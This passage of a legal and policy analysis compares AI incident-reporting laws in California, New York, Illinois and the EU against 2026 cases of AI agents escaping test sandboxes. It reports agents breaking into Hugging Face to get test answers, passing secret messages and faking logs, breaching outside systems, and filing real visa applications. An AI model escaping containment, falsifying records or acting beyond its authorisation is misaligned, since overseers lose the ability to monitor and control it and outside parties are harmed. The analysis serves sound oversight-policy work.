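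| Event | SB 53 in July 2025 | RAISE Act as first passed | Final wording in both states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt | Reportable | Only with evidence of increased risk | Not reportable |
| An agent escapes control and destroys $10 million of data | Reportable | Only with evidence of increased risk | Not reportable |
| An agent escapes control and injures one worker | Reportable | Only with evidence of increased risk | Reportable |
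| A model edits a log to deceive its developer, outside a test | Reportable | Only with evidence of increased risk | Only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| A model reaches its developer's danger threshold for the first time | Reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable |

New York removed its entries on unrequested behavior, failed controls and unauthorized use, and an escape of model weights is now reportable only if it results in injury. The new text is broader in a few respects. It covers an out-of-control model that injures one person, even if the accident provides no evidence about the risk of a catastrophe, and it lowers the casualty threshold for a catastrophe. The duty to report also extends to every frontier developer, although only large ones can be fined. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3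 million for later ones.

New York kept its 72-hour deadline. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has, so a developer cannot gain time by postponing its conclusion. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's. In practice, a developer subject to both laws will have to meet New York's deadline, but both laws cover the same narrow set of incidents.

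### Illinois

Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the act as modelled in significant part on the other two states' laws. The act's main new requirement is an annual independent audit of large developers, which does not change what they must report.

Illinois's reporting deadlines are the same as New York's, 72 hours and 24 hours, according to Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight*. Its definition of catastrophic risk also follows the familiar pattern. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) summarizes it as mass casualties or property damage through help with weapons, autonomous attacks or escape from the developer's control.

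The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's reporting duty also starts in January 2027, so California's is the only one of the three in force until then. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three laws as an apparently deliberate set. Their similarity makes compliance easier for developers, but anyone who wants the states to collect reports of harmless events must now persuade three legislatures.

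## The 2026 AI agent break-outs as a test of the definitions

Lawmakers in all three states settled their wording before the public knew of a serious case to test it against. In the summer of 2026, AI developers began to disclose that their agents had left test environments and entered other organisations' computer systems. No one is reported to have been physically hurt, so a harm test and a list of events should lead to different conclusions about whether these break-outs are reportable. The best documented one involved OpenAI, which has to comply with both SB 53 and the EU AI Act.

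### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without help, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. The company said it had been measuring how good its models were at hacking, including an unreleased one (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). For the test, it had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. The agents got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. They had been told to hack, but not to leave the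 sandbox (KQED) or to break into Hugging Face.

More details emerged in late August, after OpenAI gave two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, access to some of its records. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 of them joined the attack.

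The investigators looked only at the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards and response had worked. The public therefore knows a fair amount about what the agents did, but much less about what OpenAI knew at the time.

The known harm was small. Arnold and Llerena describe limited financial damage and no physical injury. When KQED wrote about the breach in July, it was still unclear whether the agents had taken any data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners.

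### Which words of SB 53 excluded it

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Neither statement, as Mission Local quotes them, specifies which words in the law excluded the breach. The law's definition of a critical safety incident has four entries, and the words that could exclude the breach are different in each.

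The entry on model weights doesn't fit, since the agents were looking for test answers and nobody is known to have copied a model. The entry on catastrophic risk covers only harm that has happened, and nothing at Hugging Face came near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

The loss-of-control entry is closer. OpenAI's agents had left the environment the company put them in and were doing something it had not asked for on another company's computers. Some would still dispute the label, because the law does not define "loss of control" and OpenAI could presumably have shut the models down once it understood what was happening. But the breach is excluded either way, because the entry ends with the words "causing death or bodily injury".

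Only the deception entry is open to dispute, because it doesn't require injury. Arnold and Llerena considered its three conditions in July and found it "far from clear" whether they were met.

The first condition is deception against the developer to defeat controls or monitoring. They pointed out that the agents might have just used every means available to solve the task, and that no public evidence showed an attempt to hide it. The later finding that the agents faked logs largely removes this doubt, because an agent that falsifies its activity record misleads whoever reads it, and in an internal test that is the developer.

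The second condition, that the deception happened outside a test designed to elicit it, creates an exception only for the deception entry. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking skill on a set task in a closed environment, not deception. Arnold and Llerena therefore think the breach arguably falls outside the exception, and theirs is the more natural reading of the text. KQED's statement that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running seems too broad.

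The third condition is that the episode "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to satisfy, because most improvements in a model's abilities increase the damage it could do, and a breach that injured nobody falls far short of mass casualties. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk lists autonomous cyberattacks and evasion of the developer's control as routes to catastrophe, and the agents did both. Several hundred agents cooperated in an attack while falsifying their logs, which is some evidence that the danger is greater than the developer had assumed. A cautious lawyer might therefore have advised OpenAI to report the episode.

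California's conclusion is still defensible, since "materially" sets a high threshold. But Snow spoke more than two weeks before METR published its findings, and the office didn't mention the logs in its later statement, at least as quoted.

Lawmakers at the hearing did not seem surprised that the law had produced no report. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that analysed the bill, said it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the law's thresholds when it passed. She added that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. Because reports under SB 53 are confidential, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has nothing to report or is ignoring the law.

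No federal law filled the gap. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that a company that discovers alarming AI behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it unless it involves something like a data breach or an effect on investors. All 50 states require notice when certain personal data are exposed, but these laws apply to the company that suffers the breach. If the agents had taken customer records, Hugging Face would probably have had to notify people, but OpenAI might not have had to, even though it knew why the attack had happened.

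### Whether the EU AI Act required a report

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. The notification doesn't establish that OpenAI was required to report it, because a company can report out of caution.

Under Article 3(49) alone, the case for a duty to report is weak. Nobody died or was seriously hurt. Many AI developers rely on Hugging Face, but calling the site critical infrastructure would be a stretch, and any disruption was reversible. The breach presumably cost the company money and staff time, which is not obviously "serious harm to property". The item on fundamental rights is the least clear of the four, since copying personal data could breach data protection law. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), says that most of the reported break-outs exposed no personal data.

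The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models change the result, because they count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents under the AI Act. An intrusion by hundreds of agents into a company's internal systems seems serious enough to qualify. But the guidelines are not binding, so OpenAI could have argued in court that the Act's own definition did not cover the breach.

Bastians and Herbosch conclude in *Lawfare* that the incident "was reportable under the EU AI Act, but future incidents may not be". Fischer and Presta link to that article when they write that the definition arguably would not cover the attack, so a reader who saw only their CEPA piece would get the wrong idea of what Bastians and Herbosch conclude. The two articles disagree less than they appear to, because Fischer and Presta are describing the four harms, and their next sentence mentions the guidelines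 that add cybersecurity breaches. They think it remains unclear whether OpenAI had to report.

A later incident could fall outside both the four harms and the guidelines. Suppose an agent leaves its sandbox, spends a week reading public websites and is still online when an engineer notices. It has broken into nothing outside the company and harmed nobody. Other developers and the AI Office would want to know that the containment doesn't work, but the developer would have a good argument that it didn't have to report the incident.

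The Act also may not apply to such tests at all. MLex (2026) describes an exemption for "research, testing and development" of models that are not yet on the market or in service, but the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A developer could argue that it was running a laboratory test and that the agents escaped by accident. A regulator could answer that the test stopped being a laboratory test when the agents reached someone else's servers. The exemption would also be harder to invoke for any model that customers could already use.

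The Commission takes the broad view. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties on providers of advanced models, including the duty to reduce the risk of losing control, apply from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on this, because the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a company puts something on the market.

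An earlier incident suggests how the Commission would answer. In May 2026, OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Soares, citing the news site Euractiv, writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report required by the AI Act. If so, the Commission regards at least some break-outs during testing as reportable even when there is no sign of death, injury or lasting damage. The Commission enforces the Act, but no court has yet reviewed this interpretation.

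The May incident also weakens the case that the European rule worked well in July. OpenAI reported the July break-out, which Hugging Face had already detected, but apparently did not report the May one, which fewer people knew about. A stall warning that only the two pilots know about could go unreported in the same way.

### The Commission's inquiry

The AI Office has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. By mid-September the Commission had sent AI providers a first round of formal questions about security, external testing and how they monitor their models. In October it emerged that some questions concerned the break-outs. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, mentioned the requests at a summit in Dublin. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report, the AI Office had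 judged OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. Anthropic was involved because its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the new questions covered how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their safety practices. The Commission would have had less need to ask how many incidents there were if it had received a report of every break-out, although it may also have wanted to check its own count.

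The most recent report, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), cites a Bloomberg story of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Fischer and Presta therefore overstated the Commission's action, at least formally, when they wrote that the AI Office had already "opened an investigation".

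A formal investigation could end in a fine of up to 3% of a company's annual sales, but it may not settle the meaning of "serious incident". Bloomberg's sources said that the break-outs could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The duty to assess risk is separate from the duty to report, so the Commission could find a breach without deciding whether any report was due. It would still have to address the research exemption, which matters for both duties.

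### The Medicare statistics portal

An OpenAI agent also breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, then emailed a general public inbox. The company later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

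Here too, SB 53's injury condition excludes the event. Under the AI Act, whether the event is reportable depends on the Commission's guidelines and on whether the breach of a statistics portal is serious. It probably is not serious if the agent reached only aggregate figures. A breach of a system containing patients' records would more likely be serious.

Under New York's RAISE Act as first passed, OpenAI would have started from the event instead. An agent that enters a government portal without being asked fits that law's entry on unrequested behaviour. OpenAI would then have had to decide whether the breach was "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A single intrusion into a statistics site may not be such evidence. It looks more like evidence as one of a series of break-outs by the same company's agents, but the test seems to apply to each incident separately.

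A mandatory report would not necessarily have helped Australia. Each of these laws requires reports to go to an authority in its own jurisdiction, and a report to Californian or EU authorities does not automatically reach the Australian government. European aviation authorities address this problem by copying national reports to a central database. These governments have no comparable arrangement for AI incidents.

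### Gemini and the three companies

On 18 September, Google said that one of its Gemini models had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test run by an outside laboratory. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

This case differs from the others in the model's apparent reason for acting. According to Soares, Gemini believed that the access it used was within the scope of the evaluation. It had been told to break into something and broke into the wrong thing, so it is hard to call this deception, and "loss of control" is doubtful too. Even the first RAISE text fits awkwardly. The user had requested a break-in, but of a different target, and a mistake about the boundaries of a test is weaker evidence of a coming catastrophe than a faked log.

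An entry for unauthorised access to an outside system would avoid these questions. The three companies had not agreed to take part, so the access was unauthorised regardless of why the model accessed their systems. Similarly, the entry on rejected take-offs applies whether the captain stopped because of a real fire or a faulty sensor. The report's description can record whether the agent ignored a boundary or misunderstood it, which may matter a great deal to readers.

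However, it would matter who had the duty to report. SB 53 and the RAISE Act place it on developers, and the developer was Google, not the laboratory that ran the test. If the laboratory had not disclosed what happened, Google might not have known there was anything to report. European aviation rules require a report from each organisation whose staff were directly involved.

### Twenty visa applications

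In the fourth incident, which involved no break-in, Anthropic was testing whether a model could fill out a practice copy of a US government form. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that when the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and disclosed it publicly in October.

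None of the laws would have required this report. Nobody suffered any of the harms in the AI Act, and there was no cybersecurity breach, which the Commission's guidelines would have covered. As far as anyone has said, the model did not deceive its developer. The first RAISE text might have covered the behaviour because nobody had requested it, but 20 unfinished forms are poor evidence of a danger on the scale of 100 casualties.

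More surprisingly, an entry on unauthorised access would probably have missed it too. The entry refers to access, and the government had put the form on a public website where anyone could open and submit it. The agent went wrong by acting in the real environment when it had permission to act only in a practice one. A lawyer could try to argue that filing applications for people who had not applied was an unauthorised use of the site, but the entry does not refer to use.

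The same gap appears in another episode that Anthropic disclosed, in which a model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, which also required no break-in. A list drafted with only the Hugging Face incident in mind might well have covered only break-ins. An entry about leaving the assigned environment would cover both events, and the US government's recent voluntary guidance on "control incidents" takes roughly this approach.

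### The incidents under four triggers

The table applies four triggers to these incidents. The last column uses an invented entry in the style of the European aviation list, with no harm condition. "Official" marks a public authority's position, and a name marks an argument by that author. Unmarked results are inferences from the triggers' wording and the published facts, which are limited for some incidents.

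| Incident | EU AI Act, with the Commission's guidelines | SB 53 | RAISE Act as first passed | "Unauthorised access to an outside system" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Reportable (Bastians and Herbosch); unclear (Fischer and Presta) | Not reportable (official); far from clear (Arnold and Llerena) | Probably reportable | Reportable |
| RubyGems (OpenAI) | Reportable (official, as relayed by Soares) | Probably not reportable | Depends on what the agents did | Depends on what the agents did |
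| Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | Only if the breach was serious | Not reportable | Arguable | Reportable |
| Three companies (Google's Gemini) | Only if the breaches were serious | Not reportable | Doubtful | Reportable |
| Visa forms (Anthropic) | Not reportable | Not reportable | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable |

The SB 53 column is consistent with Fischer and Presta's view that no break-out so far has clearly met the state laws' definition. The Hugging Face breach fits two of the four kinds of event in the first RAISE text, unrequested behaviour and the critical failure of controls. That text also required evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, which includes harm from a model that commits what would be a serious crime without meaningful human intervention. The agents had just done something of this kind on a small scale. OpenAI could have replied that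 stealing test answers was too far removed from causing 100 casualties to be such evidence. But the text required neither deception nor a "materially" increased risk, so the argument for reporting would have been stronger than under SB 53.

The last column looks good partly because the entry was written in hindsight. The entry fails on the visa forms, which suggests it might also miss the next unexpected event. A fairer comparison uses wording that lawmakers had written before the summer of 2026.

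In July 2025, a year before the breach, the deception entry in California's bill had no condition about catastrophic risk. Under that version, a model that faked its logs outside a test designed to elicit such deception would have been reportable for that reason alone, and OpenAI's agents did this. The drafters had not predicted an attack on Hugging Face, but they had listed a behaviour that turned out to be part of it. The duty to report would still have depended on OpenAI noticing the faked logs, and it is not publicly clear when the company did.

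Senator Wiener makes a similar claim for SB 1047, the bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. He told Mission Local that it would have covered the incident through several routes, but he did not identify the wording that would have applied. He wrote the bill, so he has an obvious interest in making this claim.

Developers also had some warning that containment could fail. KQED describes an April experiment in which a researcher dared an early version of Mythos, an Anthropic model, to escape from a sealed-off computer system and send a message once it was out. The model did so, then went further than the researcher had asked by reaching the wider internet. Before July, a drafter who knew of this could reasonably have listed escapes from a test environment as reportable events. They would have had to decide whether the entry should cover an escape that a researcher had requested. They would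 have been much less likely to think of visa forms.

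## Who decides that an event matters, and when

When drafters list an AI agent's escape from a test environment as a reportable event, they decide before any escape happens that an authority should be told. If they instead require reports of "serious harm", whoever has the facts afterwards, usually the company, decides whether an event should be reported. Legal scholars call this the choice between rules and standards.

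### Rules and standards

A rule specifies what is required before the event, while a standard leaves someone to decide that afterwards. "Drive no faster than 40 miles an hour" is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, treated the choice between the two as a matter of costs. Diver (1983), in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, loosely adapted their categories and applied them to the retirement of airline pilots.

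Suppose a regulator wants pilots to stop flying once the risk of an accident outweighs the cost of finding and training a replacement. Diver offers three wordings for the rule. The first bans pilots from flying after their sixtieth birthday, which was the American rule at the time. The second bans anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident". The third uses a set of tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and many other factors. Diver compares the wordings on transparency (whether the words have a settled meaning), accessibility (whether people can apply them easily) and congruence (whether the results match the policy).

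A rule that grounds pilots on their sixtieth birthday is clear, but it grounds many safe pilots and may let some dangerous ones keep flying. A rule against pilots who pose an "unreasonable risk" seems to match the policy's aim, yet two doctors could interpret it quite differently. Detailed tables might sort pilots accurately, if people are willing to work through them. Adding exceptions to the age limit doesn't solve the problem, because an exception for healthy 61-year-olds needs a definition of "healthy".

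Aviation's reporting law contains similar wordings. "Any rejected take-off" is precise, like the birthday rule, and "may represent a significant risk to aviation safety" is vague, like the unreasonable-risk rule. People misapply vague wording, but precise wording may draw the line in the wrong place. Diver suggests measuring the difference by giving a sample of people hypothetical cases. Their agreement with one another indicates transparency, their agreement with the rulemaker indicates congruence, and the time they take indicates accessibility. A regulator could give 30 safety engineers the facts of the Hugging Face breach and ask whether SB 53 required a report. If 15 said yes, the wording would not be transparent.

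In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) concentrates on when somebody works out what the law requires in a given situation. A lawmaker who writes a rule does this once, in advance, whereas a standard leaves it to drivers, lawyers and courts each time the situation arises. Rules therefore suit frequent, similar events, and standards suit rare, varied ones. Millions of drivers take the same bend, so it is worth having one engineer study it and post a limit. Very few drivers meet an escaped elephant, so writing a rule for that situation would probably be wasted effort.

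A rule saves effort overall when n × s > R, where n is the number of times someone has to apply the law, s is the effort the rule saves each time, and R is the extra effort of writing it. In an invented example, an entry on a reporting list that takes 2,000 extra hours to research and agree, and saves five hours per decision, would save time overall after 400 decisions. The formula leaves out the effects of wrong decisions, which could count for or against a rule.

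A harm test can be a rule rather than a standard. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, treats a law's precision separately from the choice between rules and standards. "Death or bodily injury" in SB 53 is fairly precise, and California's lawmakers fixed it in advance. But for a reporting trigger, it also matters when the harm can be known, and after a theft of model weights, it may be months before anyone knows whether it caused death or injury. The theory of rules therefore supports clear wording, whether the wording names an event or a harm, so the case for naming events needs further premises.

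Incident reporting also differs from most of the law Kaplow had in mind, where a court eventually decides what a standard requires. In incident reporting, the company applies the standard first. If it decides that an event wasn't serious and files nothing, a court, or even a regulator, may never review that decision.

### Whether AI incidents are frequent and alike

Some kinds of AI incident will probably recur. Agents built on the same few models do similar jobs for many customers, so the mistake that deleted a hospital's backup could well happen again at an accountancy firm. AI systems also broke out of test environments several times within a few months of 2026. Other incidents, such as those involving visa applications and a false tip to the police, are closer to one-offs.

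The n in the formula is the number of times someone decides whether an event is reportable, including when the answer is no. Engineers have to make this decision whenever they find something odd in an agent's logs, which raises n. But a duty that applies only to frontier developers covers few companies. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, counts roughly five frontier labs. Split among five companies, 400 decisions is 80 each. It isn't publicly known whether they face that many.

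New models may also behave in new ways, which would make entries obsolete sooner and lower n. Kaplow's result therefore favours listing behaviours that recur and using a more open test for the rest. European aviation already has something like this, since its list includes a catch-all entry for human performance.

### The argument for a list

The argument that an authority should require reports of named events, whether or not anyone was harmed, has four premises:

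1. The reporter often cannot know the harm in time.
2. The reporter has an interest in judging the harm small.
3. Software can detect a named event, and analysts can count it across companies.
4. Accidents share precursors with harmless events.

The first two are reasons to distrust a harm test, and the others are reasons to expect a list to be useful. An opponent can accept some of these reasons and still reject the conclusion.

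### Premise 1: the harm may come too late

Whether the harm comes from stolen model weights, a chatbot or a recruitment tool, the developer may learn of it months later or never.

An opponent of lists can accept this and still argue that a lawmaker can simply require reports of events that *could* cause serious harm, as NIS2 does for some cyber incidents. That test applies before anyone is harmed, and it covers dangers that nobody thought to list.

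The reply is that such a test replaces a fact the company doesn't yet have with a forecast it has to make. After a theft of model weights, its staff would have to estimate who took them, what the thieves want and how capable the model is in their hands, and they could be wrong in good faith. If the list of reportable events includes copied weights, the staff need to establish only that somebody copied them.

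A list does not remove the delay altogether, since somebody still has to notice the event.

### Premise 2: the reporter would rather it were minor

A report can bring an investigation, bad publicity and awkward questions from customers, so the company that must judge an event's seriousness is also the one that gains most from rating it low. HSE's experience with the "significant risk" condition for diving equipment suggests that this is a problem in practice.

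But a dishonest company could hide a listed event just as easily. If nobody outside the company knows that an agent edited a log, clear wording will not force anyone to mention it. Reducing the company's incentive to stay silent, for instance by protecting reports, might work better. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), a 2022 US law, takes this approach. It will exempt reports from freedom-of-information requests and stop authorities from using them as evidence in enforcement actions, according to *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026).

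Legal protection helps only to a limited extent. Frank Balonis, a security executive at the software company Kiteworks, told Poireault that CIRCIA's protection doesn't cover the underlying incident. A statute also can't protect a company from losing customers.

A list also makes concealment easier to prove. Under a vague test, a company that keeps quiet can later say that it considered the event minor, and it may even believe this. If the event is on a list, one log file or one former employee could prove that the company broke the law. Diver expects lawmakers to choose especially transparent wording for offences that are easy to conceal, such as overfishing or the unsafe transport of chemicals, because evasion is less attractive when violations are easy to prove. A list deters concealment only if there is some chance of discovery, and it doesn't prevent innocent omissions, like the stick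 shaker that the Lion Air captain left out of his report.

### Premise 3: named events are easier to detect and count

A monitoring program can flag a connection from a sealed test environment to an outside address, but not "serious harm to property", because the property belongs to someone else. If five developers flag the same kind of connection, an authority can count the connections and see whether the number is rising.

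Cybersecurity offers a partial precedent. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a new reporting form that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released in November 2026. People who fill it in say whether the incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider, and describe what they observed using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' behaviour. CISA expects better data to help it connect incidents that would otherwise look separate.

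An opponent could argue from this precedent that a harm test plus a good form might be enough, since the named behaviours are in CISA's form, not in a reporting trigger. The AI behaviours that people worry about most are also hard for software to recognise. Khan points out that loss of control has no agreed method of measurement, so a list entry that refers to it would still be a general standard.

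A good form makes submitted reports comparable, but if a company reports only harmful escapes, its reports won't show how many harmless ones came before. For loss of control, the drafter can instead list something observable, such as an agent that continues to run after a stop command. This entry will miss an agent that stops when told to but has already copied itself elsewhere. In Diver's terms, the entry is more transparent but somewhat less congruent.

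As in aviation, a company may have a high count only because it looks harder for incidents. A developer with ten times as many agents will also have more escapes even if each agent is equally safe, so comparing developers requires figures for how much their agents ran.

### Premise 4: the dispute over common causes

This is the most contested premise, and people in safety science argued over it long before AI agents existed. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that injured nobody. Safety managers often draw these figures as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many concluded that reducing the events at the bottom would also reduce major injuries.

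That conclusion assumes both that the ratio is stable and that small and large accidents have the same causes. A stable ratio doesn't imply shared causes. A town might have 300 stubbed toes for every house fire, year after year, but padding the furniture would not prevent fires. Critics such as the safety consultant Fred Manuele reject even the ratio as a general law, partly because nobody can check it against Heinrich's original records.

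The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, which killed 15 people, is a well-known warning against relying on the triangle. An independent panel led by former secretary of state James Baker found that BP had treated falling injury rates as a sign that the risk of fires and explosions at its refineries was under control. Slips and cuts have little to do with overfilled towers of flammable liquid, so a drop in those injuries did not show whether the towers were safe.

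Other evidence, however, suggests that minor and serious incidents share causes. Wright and van der Schaaf (2004), in *Accident versus near miss causation*, compared the causes of British railway incidents at three levels: injuries and deaths, damage, and near misses. Only three of 21 types of cause differed significantly in proportion between the levels, which they called qualified support for common causes. But the evidence comes from one industry, and the incidents were presumably all railway failures, so one would expect their causes to overlap more than those of a cut finger and an explosion.

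The two findings can be reconciled. Harmless events are informative when they belong to the same causal path as the accident in question and only luck or a last safety barrier prevented harm. The false stall warning on the flight before the Lion Air crash is an example. The cuts and bruises at Texas City had different causes from the accident there. A defensible list therefore names precursors of particular accidents. Listing everything that goes slightly wrong would repeat BP's mistake on a larger scale.

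For AI, some cases clearly pass this test. The hospital's deleted backup is one, because the mistake could have been a disaster without a second copy. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are another, because they left their sandbox and faked their logs, and an agent attempting something much worse would probably need to do both. But this second case rests on a plausible mechanism rather than statistics. No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so nobody can compare its causes with those of harmless incidents, as Wright and van der Schaaf did for railways. A skeptic can fairly say that a strong link between test-environment escapes and catastrophe is unproven. Reports of harmless events would supply half of the data for the comparison, which is a reason to collect at least some of them.

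### A thousand anomalies

Suppose AI developers notice 1,000 anomalies in a year. Ten are real warnings, meaning that they have the same cause as a severe accident that will follow unless someone acts. The other 990 do not lead to accidents.

Of the 1,000 anomalies, 20 cause enough harm to satisfy a harm test, and two of these are real warnings. The other eight real warnings harm nobody. The list covers 100 anomalies. Its drafters guessed moderately well, so it includes one of the two harmful warnings and four of the eight harmless ones. Everyone reports what the law requires.

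The harm test then catches two of the ten warnings (20%), and the authority receives 20 reports, of which 10% are worth reading. The list catches five warnings (50%), but only 5% of its 100 reports are worth reading. The list thus yields three extra warnings for 80 extra reports, or about 27 reports per warning. At two hours per report, an analyst would spend 160 hours on the extra reports, which seems worthwhile if any one of the three warnings prevents a severe accident.

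Suppose instead that severe accidents mostly have different causes from harmless events, so that eight of the ten warnings are among the 20 harmful anomalies and only two are among the harmless ones. Everything else stays the same.

| | Warnings caught | Reports worth reading |
|---|---|---|
| **Most warnings are harmless events** | | |
| Harm test | 2 of 10 (20%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| List | 5 of 10 (50%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
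| Both together | 6 of 10 (60%) | 6 of at most 120 (at least 5%) |
| **Most warnings are harmful events** | | |
| Harm test | 8 of 10 (80%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| List | 5 of 10 (50%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| Both together | 9 of 10 (90%) | 9 of at most 120 (at least 7.5%) |

The harm test now does better on both measures. Using both triggers catches the most warnings either way, because each catches some that the other misses, but it gives the authority more to read.

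The result also depends on the assumption that companies report honestly. If they filed only two in five of the reports the list requires, which aviation's experience makes hard to rule out, the list would catch two warnings in the first case, no more than the harm test. The example doesn't show which numbers are realistic, but it suggests that the common-cause question deserves more of a drafter's attention than the exact length of the list.

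### CIRCIA and the cost of defining incidents later

A reporting rule can't work until someone defines which events trigger a report. Diver observes that the more people have to agree on a rule, and the more their values differ, the harder it is to make the rule precise. Legislatures therefore tend to settle for open wording and leave the detail to someone else. When Congress passed CIRCIA in March 2022, it set deadlines of 72 hours for a cyber incident and 24 hours after a ransom payment, but left CISA to define which incidents count and which organisations have to report them.

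CISA proposed a definition in April 2024. As Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, explain, an incident would be reportable if it met any one of four criteria based on its impact:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability
- a serious effect on safety and resilience
- a significant disruption of operations
- a significant compromise through a third party

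Diver's retirement example shows the problem with words like "substantial", "serious" and "significant". At public meetings in June 2026, several speakers predicted that companies would over-report, sending CISA large amounts of information of little value. CISA's staff repeatedly asked speakers for specific language and objective criteria. More than four years after the law passed, the agency was still looking for wording that a company could apply without much argument.

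The law gave CISA 18 months from its proposal to publish a final rule. CISA missed that deadline in October 2025, then missed targets of May and September 2026. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October. Mascellino reported on 10 November that it was still pending and that only federal civilian agencies currently had to report incidents to CISA. The draft was not public when the law firm Wiley published *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* in October, so the final definition could still differ from the 2024 proposal. Reviews can take up to 90 days, according to Fein and colleagues, so a decision would be due by about the end of December unless the review is extended.

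In the meantime, the organisations that CIRCIA will cover, which Balonis numbers at about 316,000, have had no duty to report under a law that is more than four and a half years old. They may report voluntarily, but CISA can't know about incidents it doesn't hear of. Khan warns that the term "critical safety incident" in a federal AI law could run into the same difficulty that has held up CIRCIA.

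The delay has other causes besides the definition of an incident. Companies also objected to the range of organisations covered and to the overlap with other reporting laws. Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) adds that a lapse in the Department of Homeland Security's funding postponed the public meetings. Part of the wait was planned, because Congress never expected reports to begin in 2022.

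Leaving the detail for later does not always go this badly. The European Commission finished its aviation list the year after the 2014 regulation called for one, but it had decades of occurrence reports to draw on and an industry already used to filing them. Whoever writes a list for AI will have neither, and in that respect will be in a position closer to CISA's.

California avoided the wait by putting its definition in the statute, and SB 53 took effect about three months after the governor approved it. But the wording that excluded the Hugging Face breach will now stay in place until the legislature votes to change it.

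## How lists fail, and what can be done about it

If California's legislature amends SB 53, it can add only events that somebody has thought of. Lists have three other weaknesses: companies can redefine or avoid a listed event, a long list can produce more reports than anyone has time to read, and mandatory reporting may discourage companies from sharing information voluntarily. American rules for self-driving cars, which are AI systems, offer evidence on all four problems.

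### Events that nobody foresaw

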